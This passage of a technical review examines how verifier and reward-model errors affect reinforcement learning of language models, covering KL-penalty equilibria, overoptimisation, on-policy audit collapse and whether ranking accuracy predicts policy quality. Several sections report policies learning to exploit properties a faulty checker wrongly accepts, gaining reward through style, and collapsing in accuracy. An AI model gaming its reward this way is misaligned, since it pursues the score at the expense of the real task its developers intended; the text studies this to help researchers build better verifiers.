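A team with a fixed budget may have to stop before a slowly learning policy catches up. A KL penalty can also make the loss permanent, because training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the initial policy. In the simplest version of the equation, with a penalty of strength β and an initial share *p*<sub>0</sub> of correct completions, this happens when

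$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p)$$

If *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.2 and η/β is 10, the policy reaches 87 per cent correct with a perfect verifier. With a verifier that misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of incorrect ones (*J* = 0.5), it reaches 69 per cent, and longer training would not close that gap.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

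A model can improve even when *J* is zero. In one of the reviewed studies, random rewards, which have a *J* of zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Training may have strengthened a useful habit the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. The model that improved under the language-model judge in Cai and colleagues' experiment was also Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so that improvement is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were good.

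### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

Many real errors are *systematic*, meaning they depend on some property of the completion, such as its wording or format. Unlike random errors, a policy can learn to cause these by producing a property that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct completion and also every completion with a certain property that is unrelated to correctness. Let *h* be the share of completions with this property and *p* the share that are correct. Completions with the property get a reward of 1 and those without it get *p* on average, so the property adds 1 − *p* to the average reward. Correct completions also get 1, while incorrect ones get *h* on average, so correctness adds 1 − *h*, which is *J*.

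If *h* starts at 2 per cent, *J* is 0.98 and the AUC is 0.99, so the verifier looks excellent. But the policy may learn the property before it learns to solve the problems, because the verifier accepts completions with the property on every prompt, while each problem needs its own solution. Once 99 per cent of completions have the property, *J* is 0.01. With 20 per cent of completions correct and groups of four, the verifier would then accept all four completions 97 per cent of the time, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

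The result is worse if the property makes a correct answer less likely. Suppose 5 per cent of completions have the property and are always wrong, while 20 per cent of the others are right. The verifier accepts 6 per cent of incorrect completions, which gives it an AUC of 0.97. If training leads the policy to give every completion the property, accuracy falls to zero. A verifier that accepts half of all incorrect completions at random has an AUC of 0.75, yet in theory it would train the policy towards perfect accuracy.

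*J* never becomes negative in this example, because the verifier accepts every correct completion. The average advantage of incorrect completions also stays below that of correct ones. But this average includes both the incorrect completions that the verifier rejects and those it accepts. The accepted ones gain probability, so the policy can collapse even if *J* never becomes negative.

### The controlled study

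Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced all of these outcomes in experiments on decimal arithmetic. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker, then trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for up to 500 steps using a variant of GRPO. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected correct answers written in the models' usual way. The false negative rate began near 100 per cent and dropped quickly once the models found another way to answer. A policy can't adapt in this way if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, because it then gets no useful signal there.

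Systematic false positives did lasting damage to the policy's accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker. It levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the checker wrongly accepted responses with one exploitable property, and fell to 0.6 per cent with another. A property that fooled the checker only half the time had no such effect, because the policy did not learn to exploit it.

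To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure whether a property tends to go with correct answers. They grade completions with the perfect checker, compute the advantages, and average them over the set *S* of completions that have the property:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^{*}$$

They call this the *conditional advantage*. In the example above, where completions with the property were always wrong, it is −0.48. They estimated it for many properties from 10,240 completions written before training. The table summarises what usually happened when the checker rewarded the property.

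| Conditional advantage | Property common at the start | Property rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Accuracy stops rising too early | The property can spread along with correct answers, with the same result |
| Negative | Accuracy collapses | The property becomes rarer and has little effect |

A verifier with a lower error rate can still train a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker to accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy stopped rising at a mediocre level. They then limited the accepted wrong answers to those that were too high, or to those that were too low. This produced fewer false positives at the start, but the final policies were worse, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

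Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn most of the early plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases all outputs still came to have the property, but the faulty checker then accepted everything, so only the steps with the perfect checker changed the policy much.

These experiments used small models, a simple task and errors that the experimenters designed. Gupta and Joshi's review shows that ordinary verifiers can cause similar failures, but that not every systematic error spreads. In one study, incomplete unit tests for Python programs raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

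### Accurate scores that are too close together

With graded scores, training can stall even if the reward model never misorders a pair. For the softmax policy used earlier, the gradient for completion *i* is π<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*), where π<sub>i</sub> is the completion's probability, *s*<sub>i</sub> is its score and *s̄* is the average score under the policy. The absolute values of these gradients add up to at most the standard deviation of the scores under the policy. If the completions the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

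Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general. The training time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The result also applies to a reward model that orders every pair correctly, since its scores could be almost the same for all likely completions and differ widely only for completions that the policy never generates.

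A very inaccurate reward model can still train a policy quickly. It only has to score one good completion much higher than everything else, even if it ranks the rest in the wrong order. The policy must already produce that completion occasionally, because training takes longer the less likely the completion is at the start.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward functions, using a gold reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. One reward function kept the gold model's exact ranking but moved the scores closer together. The others were trained on different mixtures of data. All were on a common overall scale, and the table shows some of them.

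| Reward used for training | Ranking accuracy on the initial policy's completions | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, using only the policy's completions | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Learned, using none of the policy's completions | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Gold order with compressed scores | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The compressed scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model raised it more than the gold reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

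High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the model ranks completions in the wrong order. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every initial policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise correspondingly. Which of the four worked best depended on the initial policy, because a model whose scores separate one policy's completions may barely separate another's.

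The main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts an average score but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. This division should make low variance matter less in GRPO without a KL penalty, but it would also magnify any random errors in scores that are very close together.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues go further and argue that some errors help. They analyse a single prompt and a softmax policy trained with exact gradients. In the simplest case, the push on a completion is, as before, its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average, so whether an error matters depends on both factors.

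A scoring error usually does little harm if the completion's score is below the policy's average at the start of training. Training lowers the probability of such a completion, and keeps lowering it because the average score never falls. It therefore makes little difference whether a poor answer scores −0.5 or −0.9. The exception is an error that puts the best completion below the average, because the policy needs to find that completion.

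Errors on completions that the initial policy almost never produces are also benign, but this is guaranteed only if the combined probability of those completions is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. For one unit of training time and typical values of the other terms, the probability must be below about one in a million to keep the final policy within 1 per cent of the one trained on true quality. An error that affects 2 per cent of completions is far too common for the guarantee to apply.

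The beneficial errors come from the way policies get stuck on mediocre completions. Suppose the best completion has a quality of 1 and a probability of 2 per cent. A mediocre one has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent. The remaining 68 per cent consists of thousands of different bad completions with a quality of −1. The average is −0.42, and the pushes from a perfectly accurate reward are:

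- best completion: 0.02 × 1.42 = 0.028
- mediocre completion: 0.30 × 1.22 = 0.366

The mediocre completion gets a push 13 times stronger than the best one because the policy generates it more often. Probabilities add up to 1, so the best completion becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre completion has 99 per cent of the probability and the best one has 0.1 per cent, the push on the best is only about 0.0002. The policy will eventually shift to the best completion, but this may take an extremely long time.

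If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre completion a score of −1, the average score falls to −0.96, and the pushes become 0.039 for the best completion and −0.012 for the mediocre one. The policy then moves directly towards the best completion. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this mistake saves has no upper limit as the best completion's initial probability approaches zero. The mistake would still lower the reward model's ranking accuracy.

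Scoring a mediocre completion too low can help only if its quality lies between the initial average and the best, and the policy is more likely to write it than the best one. If the two completions have enough in common, learning the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely, so the policy may not get stuck on the mediocre one. Introducing this error on purpose is risky, because if the best completion is so rare that training never samples it, a low score for the mediocre one removes the only useful signal.

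The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad completion above the best one, because maximising the score then leads to the wrong completion. A smaller error, scoring a bad completion between the initial average and the best, can also be harmful. If the policy generates that completion more often than the best one, training can get stuck on it for the same reason it can get stuck on a mediocre one.

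Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formal requirements. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only the easy one, while the policy trained with the stricter reward could learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. In other experiments partial credit succeeded where the strict reward failed, so the difference in difficulty alone does not determine which reward works better. They also used their categories to modify ranking accuracy so that it does not penalise errors unlikely to do harm.

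### Overoptimisation

Many scoring errors only start to matter after long training. The score keeps rising, but true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the starting point for measuring it. They optimised against learned reward models, used a gold reward model as the truth, and looked for formulas that described the gain in true quality. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted well:

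$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. In best-of-*n* selection, true quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain reaches its maximum of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 and falls back to zero at 25.

The constant α describes how well the scores work at the start of optimisation, and β describes how quickly they stop working as it continues. If the only errors in the scores were normally distributed noise, β would be zero and true quality would rise linearly with *d* under a KL penalty. Testing the scores on the initial policy's completions mainly provides information about α.

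In recent experiments by Razin and colleagues, policies trained for long enough on a learned reward model stopped improving sooner than the policy trained on the gold reward, and some got worse. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality while moving less from the initial policy. Accuracy may therefore matter more in a long run than after one epoch, when reward variance correlated more strongly with progress than accuracy did.

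Gupta and Joshi's review includes several cases from training on reasoning tasks. In one, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained using a reward model designed to judge individual steps, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71 to 31 per cent. In another, rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43 per cent of its gain in reward, which means that much of the gain had come from style. Even when a fixed program checked answers to logic puzzles, the reward and true performance diverged after about 250 steps.

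It is hard to predict when a scoring error will affect training. In one experiment, ten training runs on mathematics problems used the same accept-or-reject judge and differed only in random seed. Five collapsed, mostly after the policy found a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted. Because the runs shared a judge, measuring it before training could not have shown which ones would collapse.

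## Which completions the reward model is tested on

Ranking accuracy, AUC and selection regret depend on the completions in the test as well as on the reward model. If the wrong answers are easy to spot, a poor reward model can have a high AUC. If the policy later makes different mistakes, the AUC can change even though the reward model is the same.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

Weng and Huang tested video verifiers on a shell game. Each video shows an object under one of three cups, then the cups changing places with the object hidden. The verifier scores written accounts of where the object was at each step. The *win rate* here is the ranking accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong account, with a tie counting as half a point.

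Some wrong accounts started under the wrong cup, which the first frames contradict. Others started and ended under the right cups and went wrong only in between. Qwen3-VL-32B had a win rate of 0.935 against the first kind and 0.500 (chance) against the second. Across six combinations of model and task, including a similar task with switches, win rates fell from 0.85–0.96 to 0.46–0.58. Weng and Huang kept only combinations that showed a clear drop, so these are the strongest cases. They excluded GLM-4.5V on the switches task, where the win rate fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

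A model with a low win rate against hard wrong answers may still be able to judge them. Weng and Huang also made pairs of videos that share the same two accounts, where the account that is right for one video is wrong for the other. A model passes only if it chooses correctly for both videos, so guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time. When the models answered immediately, they passed only 2 to 9 per cent of these tests, mostly because they gave the same answer twice. When they wrote out their reasoning first, three of the four passed 70 to 100 per cent, while Molmo2-8B rose only to 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

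### Choosing a verifier on the wrong mistakes

The choice of wrong answers can also change which verifier a team selects. For 400 natural videos, Weng and Huang paired a true statement with two false ones. In one video, the true statement is that some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. One false statement denies that the phone ever appears, and the other changes a detail by describing the jars as fully visible. A verifier can reject the denial just by detecting the phone, but it has to check the jars to reject the changed detail. Two annotators judged every statement against the full videos, and both confirmed the intended labels on 383 of the 400 videos for each kind of false statement.

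The candidates were Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.5V, InternVL3.5-38B and Molmo2-8B, each answering either immediately or after written reasoning. Weng and Huang repeatedly selected the most accurate of these eight options on 320 videos and tested it on the other 80. They compared selecting on denials with selecting on changed details. In both cases they tested the selected option on changed details, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

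| Options | Accuracy if chosen on denials | Accuracy if chosen on changed details | Cost in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 54.1% | 63.0% | 8.9 (2.5 to 15.3) |
| Four that answer at once | 54.1% | 64.4% | 10.3 (3.8 to 16.7) |
| Four that reason first | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 (−1.9 to 10.9) |

When all eight options were available, selection on denials always led to InternVL answering at once. InternVL rejected most denials even without the videos. Its accuracy on them fell only from 86.5 to 74.6 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 66.6 to 8.3 per cent. Selection on changed details always led to Qwen, usually answering at once.

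InternVL was the better verifier on denials, scoring 81.9 per cent against 55.8 per cent for Qwen with the options chosen on changed details. The right choice depends on which mistakes the verifier will need to detect, so Weng and Huang examined 100 wrong answers from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong, 3 denied the event and 24 contained other errors.

Each verifier then chose the best of five answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for each video. The first answer was correct 44 per cent of the time. Choosing with InternVL raised this to about 48 per cent, and choosing with Qwen raised it to about 53 per cent, so InternVL, the verifier chosen on denials, achieved roughly half of Qwen's improvement. The difference between them was 5.0 or 5.5 points, depending on how a few answers of unknown correctness are counted, and the lower estimate has an interval of 1.3 to 8.7.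 A perfect verifier would have reached about 72 per cent, so the selection regret was about 0.24 for InternVL and 0.19 for Qwen.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The loss was positive in every split, but on one separate division into two halves it was only 4.75 points, and the interval included zero. Selecting on a second set of videos and testing on the first gave a loss of 8.9 points, while selecting on the first and testing on the second gave 3.6. Weng and Huang planned the analysis after seeing each model's accuracy, although they fixed the selection rules before calculating any losses. They didn't train a policy with the selected verifiers. Wen and colleagues did train policies when they varied the source of the test responses.

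### Why AUC can fall as the policy improves

The seemingly natural remedy, testing on the current policy's own completions, also has a problem. Suppose a successful completion must meet two requirements, F and M, but the verifier scores only F. The evaluator computes the verifier's AUC by comparing successful completions with failures. Failures that break F, which the verifier should detect, are *own failures*. Failures that meet F and break only M are *cross failures*, and *q* is their share of all failures.

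When AUC compares a random success with a random failure, the failure is a cross failure with probability *q*, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where *A*<sub>own</sub> is the AUC for successes against own failures and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is the AUC for successes against cross failures. A perfect checker of F gives 1 to every completion that meets F and 0 to every other. It ranks every success above every own failure, so *A*<sub>own</sub> is 1. But it gives successes and cross failures the same score, so *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 1/2, and

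$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

As the policy learns to meet F, fewer completions miss it, so *q*, the share of failures that meet F but not M, rises. Suppose half of all completions meet M, independently of F, and training raises the share that meet F from 30 to 90 per cent. The success rate triples from 15 to 45 per cent, but *q* rises from 0.18 to 0.82, and the AUC of a perfect checker of F falls from 0.91 to 0.59.

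Cieślak and Łubiński call this *on-policy audit collapse* and observed it in two tasks. In the engine-design task, the verifier scores feasibility but not mass. In the other task, the answer to a GSM8K problem must be correct and appear in a box, and the verifier scores whether it appears in a box. The table compares their learned verifiers with perfect checkers of the same requirements.

| Task and policy | Successful completions | *q* | AUC, perfect checker | AUC, learned verifier | Learned verifier, own failures only |
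|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, before training | 2.6% | 0.33 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Engines, after training | 13.4% | 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K, before training | 30.2% | 0.16 | 0.922 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, after training | 64.7% | 0.96 | 0.519 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The change can come early in training. In one run on the engine task, *q* had risen from 0.34 to 0.95 by step 250 of 1,500, when only 9 per cent of designs were successful.

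With an AUC of 0.53, the feasibility score alone can no longer pick out successful designs, because nearly all the remaining failures are feasible. The verifier may still judge feasibility as well as it did before.

The overall AUC may not even limit how good or bad the verifier is at its own job. If *A*<sub>cross</sub> could be anything from 0 to 1, the mixture formula gives

$$\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\mathrm{AUC}-q}{1-q}\Big) \;\le\; A_{\text{own}} \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1,\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-q}\Big)$$

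If the AUC is 0.80 and *q* is 0.33, *A*<sub>own</sub> must be at least 0.70. If the AUC is 0.53 and *q* is 0.97, *A*<sub>own</sub> could be anything from 0 to 1. Any value is possible whenever *q* is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC.

### When the worse verifier gets the higher AUC

Suppose verifier *f* is better at detecting own failures, and verifier *g* happens to pick up some information about M, so that it is better at ranking successes above cross failures. Let Δ<sub>own</sub> be *f*'s lead in *A*<sub>own</sub> and Δ<sub>cross</sub> be *g*'s lead in *A*<sub>cross</sub>. By the mixture formula,

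$$\mathrm{AUC}(g)-\mathrm{AUC}(f) = q\,\Delta_{\text{cross}} - (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{own}}$$

which is positive when

$$q > q^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{cross}}}$$

On the engine task, the perfect checker has an *A*<sub>own</sub> of 1 and an *A*<sub>cross</sub> of 0.5, while the learned verifier has 0.966 and 0.519. The learned verifier therefore has the higher AUC when *q* is above 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64. After training, *q* was 0.97, and the AUC was 0.532 for the learned verifier and 0.515 for the perfect checker. On GSM8K, the learned verifier's *A*<sub>cross</sub> was below 0.5, so the perfect checker had the higher AUC at any *q*.

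Cieślak and Łubiński found a larger reversal in short comments labelled by emotion, where F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A verifier trained to detect annoyance did so with an AUC of 0.68. Adding a gratitude score reduced that AUC to 0.57 but raised the AUC against overall success from 0.44 to 0.68. They picked this pair of emotions after looking at the data, so the result shows that the reversal can happen with ordinary text, but not how often it does.

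For any *q*, the scorer that best predicts overall success has the highest possible AUC. A team that keeps choosing scorers by AUC will therefore turn its checker of F into a general predictor of success. That might be fine if the predictor replaced the whole scoring system, but on the engine task a single predictor of success achieved only about half the possible gain from best-of-16 selection. A selector that first removed designs with poor feasibility scores and then compared masses achieved at least 90 per cent.

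### Retraining on fresh samples

If the AUC falls, a team may retrain the verifier on the policy's latest completions. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs that process heart recordings. Their verifier checks whether a program is valid and stays within its time and memory limits. The original verifier was trained on completions generated before the policy's training and was almost perfect. They retrained two kinds of verifier, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, on completions from two trained policies. The table shows the results for the decision trees with the Llama-based policy.

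| Verifier | AUC on the limits, original policy | AUC on the limits, unfamiliar policy | AUC against overall success | Best-of-16 choices that break the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 15.1% |
| Retrained with success labels | 0.567 | 0.493 | 0.564 | 20.6% |
| Retrained with limit labels | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.494 | 17.7% |
| Limit labels plus earlier completions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.617 | 15.1% |

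About 15 per cent of choices break the limits whatever the verifier does, because some pools contain no program within them.

Success labels train the verifier on the wrong task, because they mark a program as bad even if it stays within the limits and fails for another reason. Retraining on these labels reduced the verifier's AUC on the limits in all four combinations of policy and verifier, to between 0.52 and 0.91.

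With labels for the limits themselves, the problem was that the new data contained few examples of violations, because the trained policies rarely broke the limits. This seriously lowered the AUC only in the combination shown in the table. In the other three, the AUC stayed at 0.994 or above. Adding an equal number of completions from the original policy kept it at 1.000 in all four combinations.

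Cieślak and Łubiński also calculated the effect of a simple rule that retrains the verifier with success labels whenever its AUC against overall success drops by 0.05. The rule would have replaced the original verifier in all four combinations, and the share of best-of-16 choices that were successful would have fallen from 53.0 to 49.1 per cent. Retraining raised the monitored AUC in two combinations and lowered it in the other two, although they had predicted a clear rise for one of the policies.

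### The repair, and when it is needed

The fix is to test the verifier on failures that break F and to keep such failures in its training data. The simplest way to find them is to label a random sample of the policy's failures by cause, but this takes more labels as the policy improves. When *q* is 0.97, only 3 failures in 100 break F, so finding 100 of them takes about 3,300 labels. If the policy no longer breaks F, labelling its failures won't find any.

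The alternative is to reuse failures from an earlier policy. Cieślak and Łubiński propose building two test sets from stored failures, with different known shares *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, and solving the mixture formula for the unknown:

$$A_{\text{own}} = \frac{q_2\,\mathrm{AUC}_1 - q_1\,\mathrm{AUC}_2}{q_2-q_1}$$

If the AUC is 0.9 at a *q* of 0.2 and 0.6 at a *q* of 0.8, *A*<sub>own</sub> is (0.72 − 0.12)/0.6, or 1. A team that has already sorted its failures by cause can compute *A*<sub>own</sub> from them directly, which is simpler. The formula is unreliable for two ordinary policy checkpoints, because the failures within each group may have changed along with the groups' shares.

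This problem arises only when a team tests a verifier meant for one requirement on the current policy's completions, uses overall success as the label, and acts on the result. A team with trustworthy labels for the requirement can avoid it by using those instead, provided the test still contains enough failures. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing system runs the whole loop, although its parts are common. Some developers score completions on separate criteria, and some update reward models with fresh completions. The retraining experiment used small verifiers and a requirement that a program can check exactly. Nobody has yet repeated it with a language model as the verifier, or trained a policy on the damaged verifier.

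### Verifiers that miss more of the new mistakes

A falling number can also mean that the verifier is missing more errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge its own and the others' solutions without an answer key. They measured the *true negative rate*, the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects, on problems where every model had made at least one mistake.

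Verifiers detected fewer of the mistakes made by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17 per cent of those written by Qwen3-32B. Verifiers accepted correct solutions from strong models slightly more often, but this can't offset the drop in detected mistakes. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its AUC would be at most 0.84 on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 on those from Qwen3-32B.

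Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models' solutions often contain contradictions or other obvious errors. Strong models make fewer of these, and their wrong solutions tend to follow consistently from one early slip, such as a missed case, and look well argued.

Verifiers also help strong models less. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to filter solutions narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest models, filtering added at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A test built from a weak model's mistakes could therefore show a large difference between two verifiers that would be about equally useful for a strong policy.

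Imperfect answer keys could explain only a small part of the fall from 68 to 17 per cent. If a strong model solves 90 of 100 problems and the answer key wrongly marks 2 of those solutions as incorrect, 2 of the model's 12 apparent mistakes are correct, and a good verifier should accept them. The verifier and the stronger model also come from the same developer, which might give them similar blind spots, although the trend appeared for nearly all the verifiers. The more important limitation is that Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training.

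There is less evidence from training itself. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and they treat it as a hypothesis that verifiers with an answer key become less accurate during training. But they cite a reward model for reasoning steps that did lose accuracy during reinforcement learning. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria for which answers newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Part of the rise could be another effect of the mix of answers, because even a judge with constant error rates would have a larger share of wrong credits once the policy ran out of real improvements.

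### Telling the two cases apart

In both the engine task and the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier stayed the same while the failures changed. Suppose a verifier rejects 90 per cent of solutions with surface errors and 10 per cent of wrong solutions that are well argued. It rejects 68 per cent of all wrong solutions if 72 per cent of them have surface errors, but only 17 per cent if 9 per cent do. However, a mathematics verifier is supposed to reject well-argued mistakes, whereas a feasibility checker is not meant to reject a feasible design with the wrong mass.

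When failures can be sorted by the requirement they break, the change in AUC between two policies splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \underbrace{\Delta q\,(\bar A_{\text{cross}}-\bar A_{\text{own}})}_{\text{different mix of failures}} + \underbrace{(1-\bar q)\,\Delta A_{\text{own}} + \bar q\,\Delta A_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{different ranking within each group}}$$

A bar marks the average of the values before and after training. For the learned verifier on the engine task, the AUC fell by 0.27. The change in the mix lowered it by 0.29, and better ranking within the groups raised it by 0.02.

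The second part would show real failures of the same verifier. In a separate experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński optimised a different kind of generator against the feasibility score without limiting the values in its designs. The verifier gave the resulting designs a feasibility of 0.9999, but only 1.8 per cent were feasible. The AUC against overall success can be as poor in this case as with the perfect checker.

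A team that tests only on stored failures would miss such a problem, because those failures contain only the mistakes of earlier policies. For one generator, the feasibility verifier's *A*<sub>own</sub> was 0.965 on ordinary design requirements and 0.821 on more extreme ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A team would need to test on both stored and fresh failures and report the results separately for each requirement. If the verifier still rejects the old failures but accepts new ones that break the same requirement, it needs retraining with examples of both. If it rejects both and only the AUC against overall success has fallen, retraining is unnecessary and could make the verifier worse.

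## How well the measures have predicted training results

Researchers can test a measure directly by training policies on several reward models and checking whether the reward models that scored better on the measure produced better policies. They usually report the result as a correlation. Pearson's correlation uses the values, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Both range from −1 for a reversed relation, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for perfect agreement. Most published tests have examined ranking accuracy.

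### Accuracy in a controlled simulation

In 2024, Wen and colleagues made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on the 2,733 distinct prompts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and optimised policies on the same prompts. The table compares accuracy with the normalised drop ratio, their stand-in for policy regret.

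| Agreement with accuracy | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate reward model also produced the best policy, 1/2 if it produced the second best, and so on. Picking one of nine reward models at random would give an average of 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing, but it often didn't select the reward model that produced the best policy.

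The PPO correlation is uncertain. The main experiment gave a Spearman correlation of 0.61, but when Wen and colleagues studied the KL penalty with the same ten reward models, they got 0.48 without a penalty, in what appears to be the same setting. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, perhaps because it kept training closer to the initial policy and made it more stable. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so accuracy became a worse predictor of which reward model was best, though it predicted the overall ranking better.

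They also tried other measures, using five responses per prompt instead of two.

| Measure | Spearman, best-of-*n* | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Kendall's tau and accuracy should rank reward models the same way when there are no ties, and ties were rare here. Their correlations still differ by 0.01 to 0.015, so a gap of that size between any two rows means very little. The extra responses mostly made the result steadier. Across 64 random versions of the test set, the reported spread of accuracy's correlation with best-of-*n* results fell from 0.039 to 0.015.

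The best-of-5 gain is a direct test of selection regret. It divides the improvement from choosing by score by the improvement from choosing perfectly:

$$\frac{q_{\hat\imath}-\bar q}{\max_i q_i-\bar q} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{SR}_5}{\max_i q_i-\bar q}$$

where *q̄* is the average quality of the five responses. It predicted training results about as well as accuracy did, even for best-of-*n* selection, where it might have been expected to do better.

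Calibration error is the average gap between the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by a reward model's scores and how often the model was right. It barely predicted training results. Doubling every score changes a reward model's calibration without changing which response it prefers.

A team with money for more labels can spend it on more prompts or on more responses per prompt. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, having more responses per prompt generally predicted training results better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons and simulated annotators who make mistakes. Extra responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-*n* results, although the returns diminished quickly on a small budget. They made no significant difference to predictions of PPO results.

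Drawing the test responses from the policy's initial model did not reliably raise the correlation either. For best-of-*n* selection, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.70 for responses from Vicuna-7B, an older model. For PPO, it was 0.65, the highest of the four sources tested, but the lead was about the size of the sampling error.

The choice of prompts mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-*n*, but only 0.15 under PPO. Under PPO, accuracy on safety prompts predicted results on ordinary chat (0.61) better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.35). Best-of-*n* treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO updates one policy on all of them, so training on one kind of prompt may change the answers to another.

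These ten reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, which probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on different amounts of the same data, whose accuracies were much more similar. Among these models, accuracy correlated much less with best-of-*n* results than it did among reward models built from language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

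### Policies judged by people

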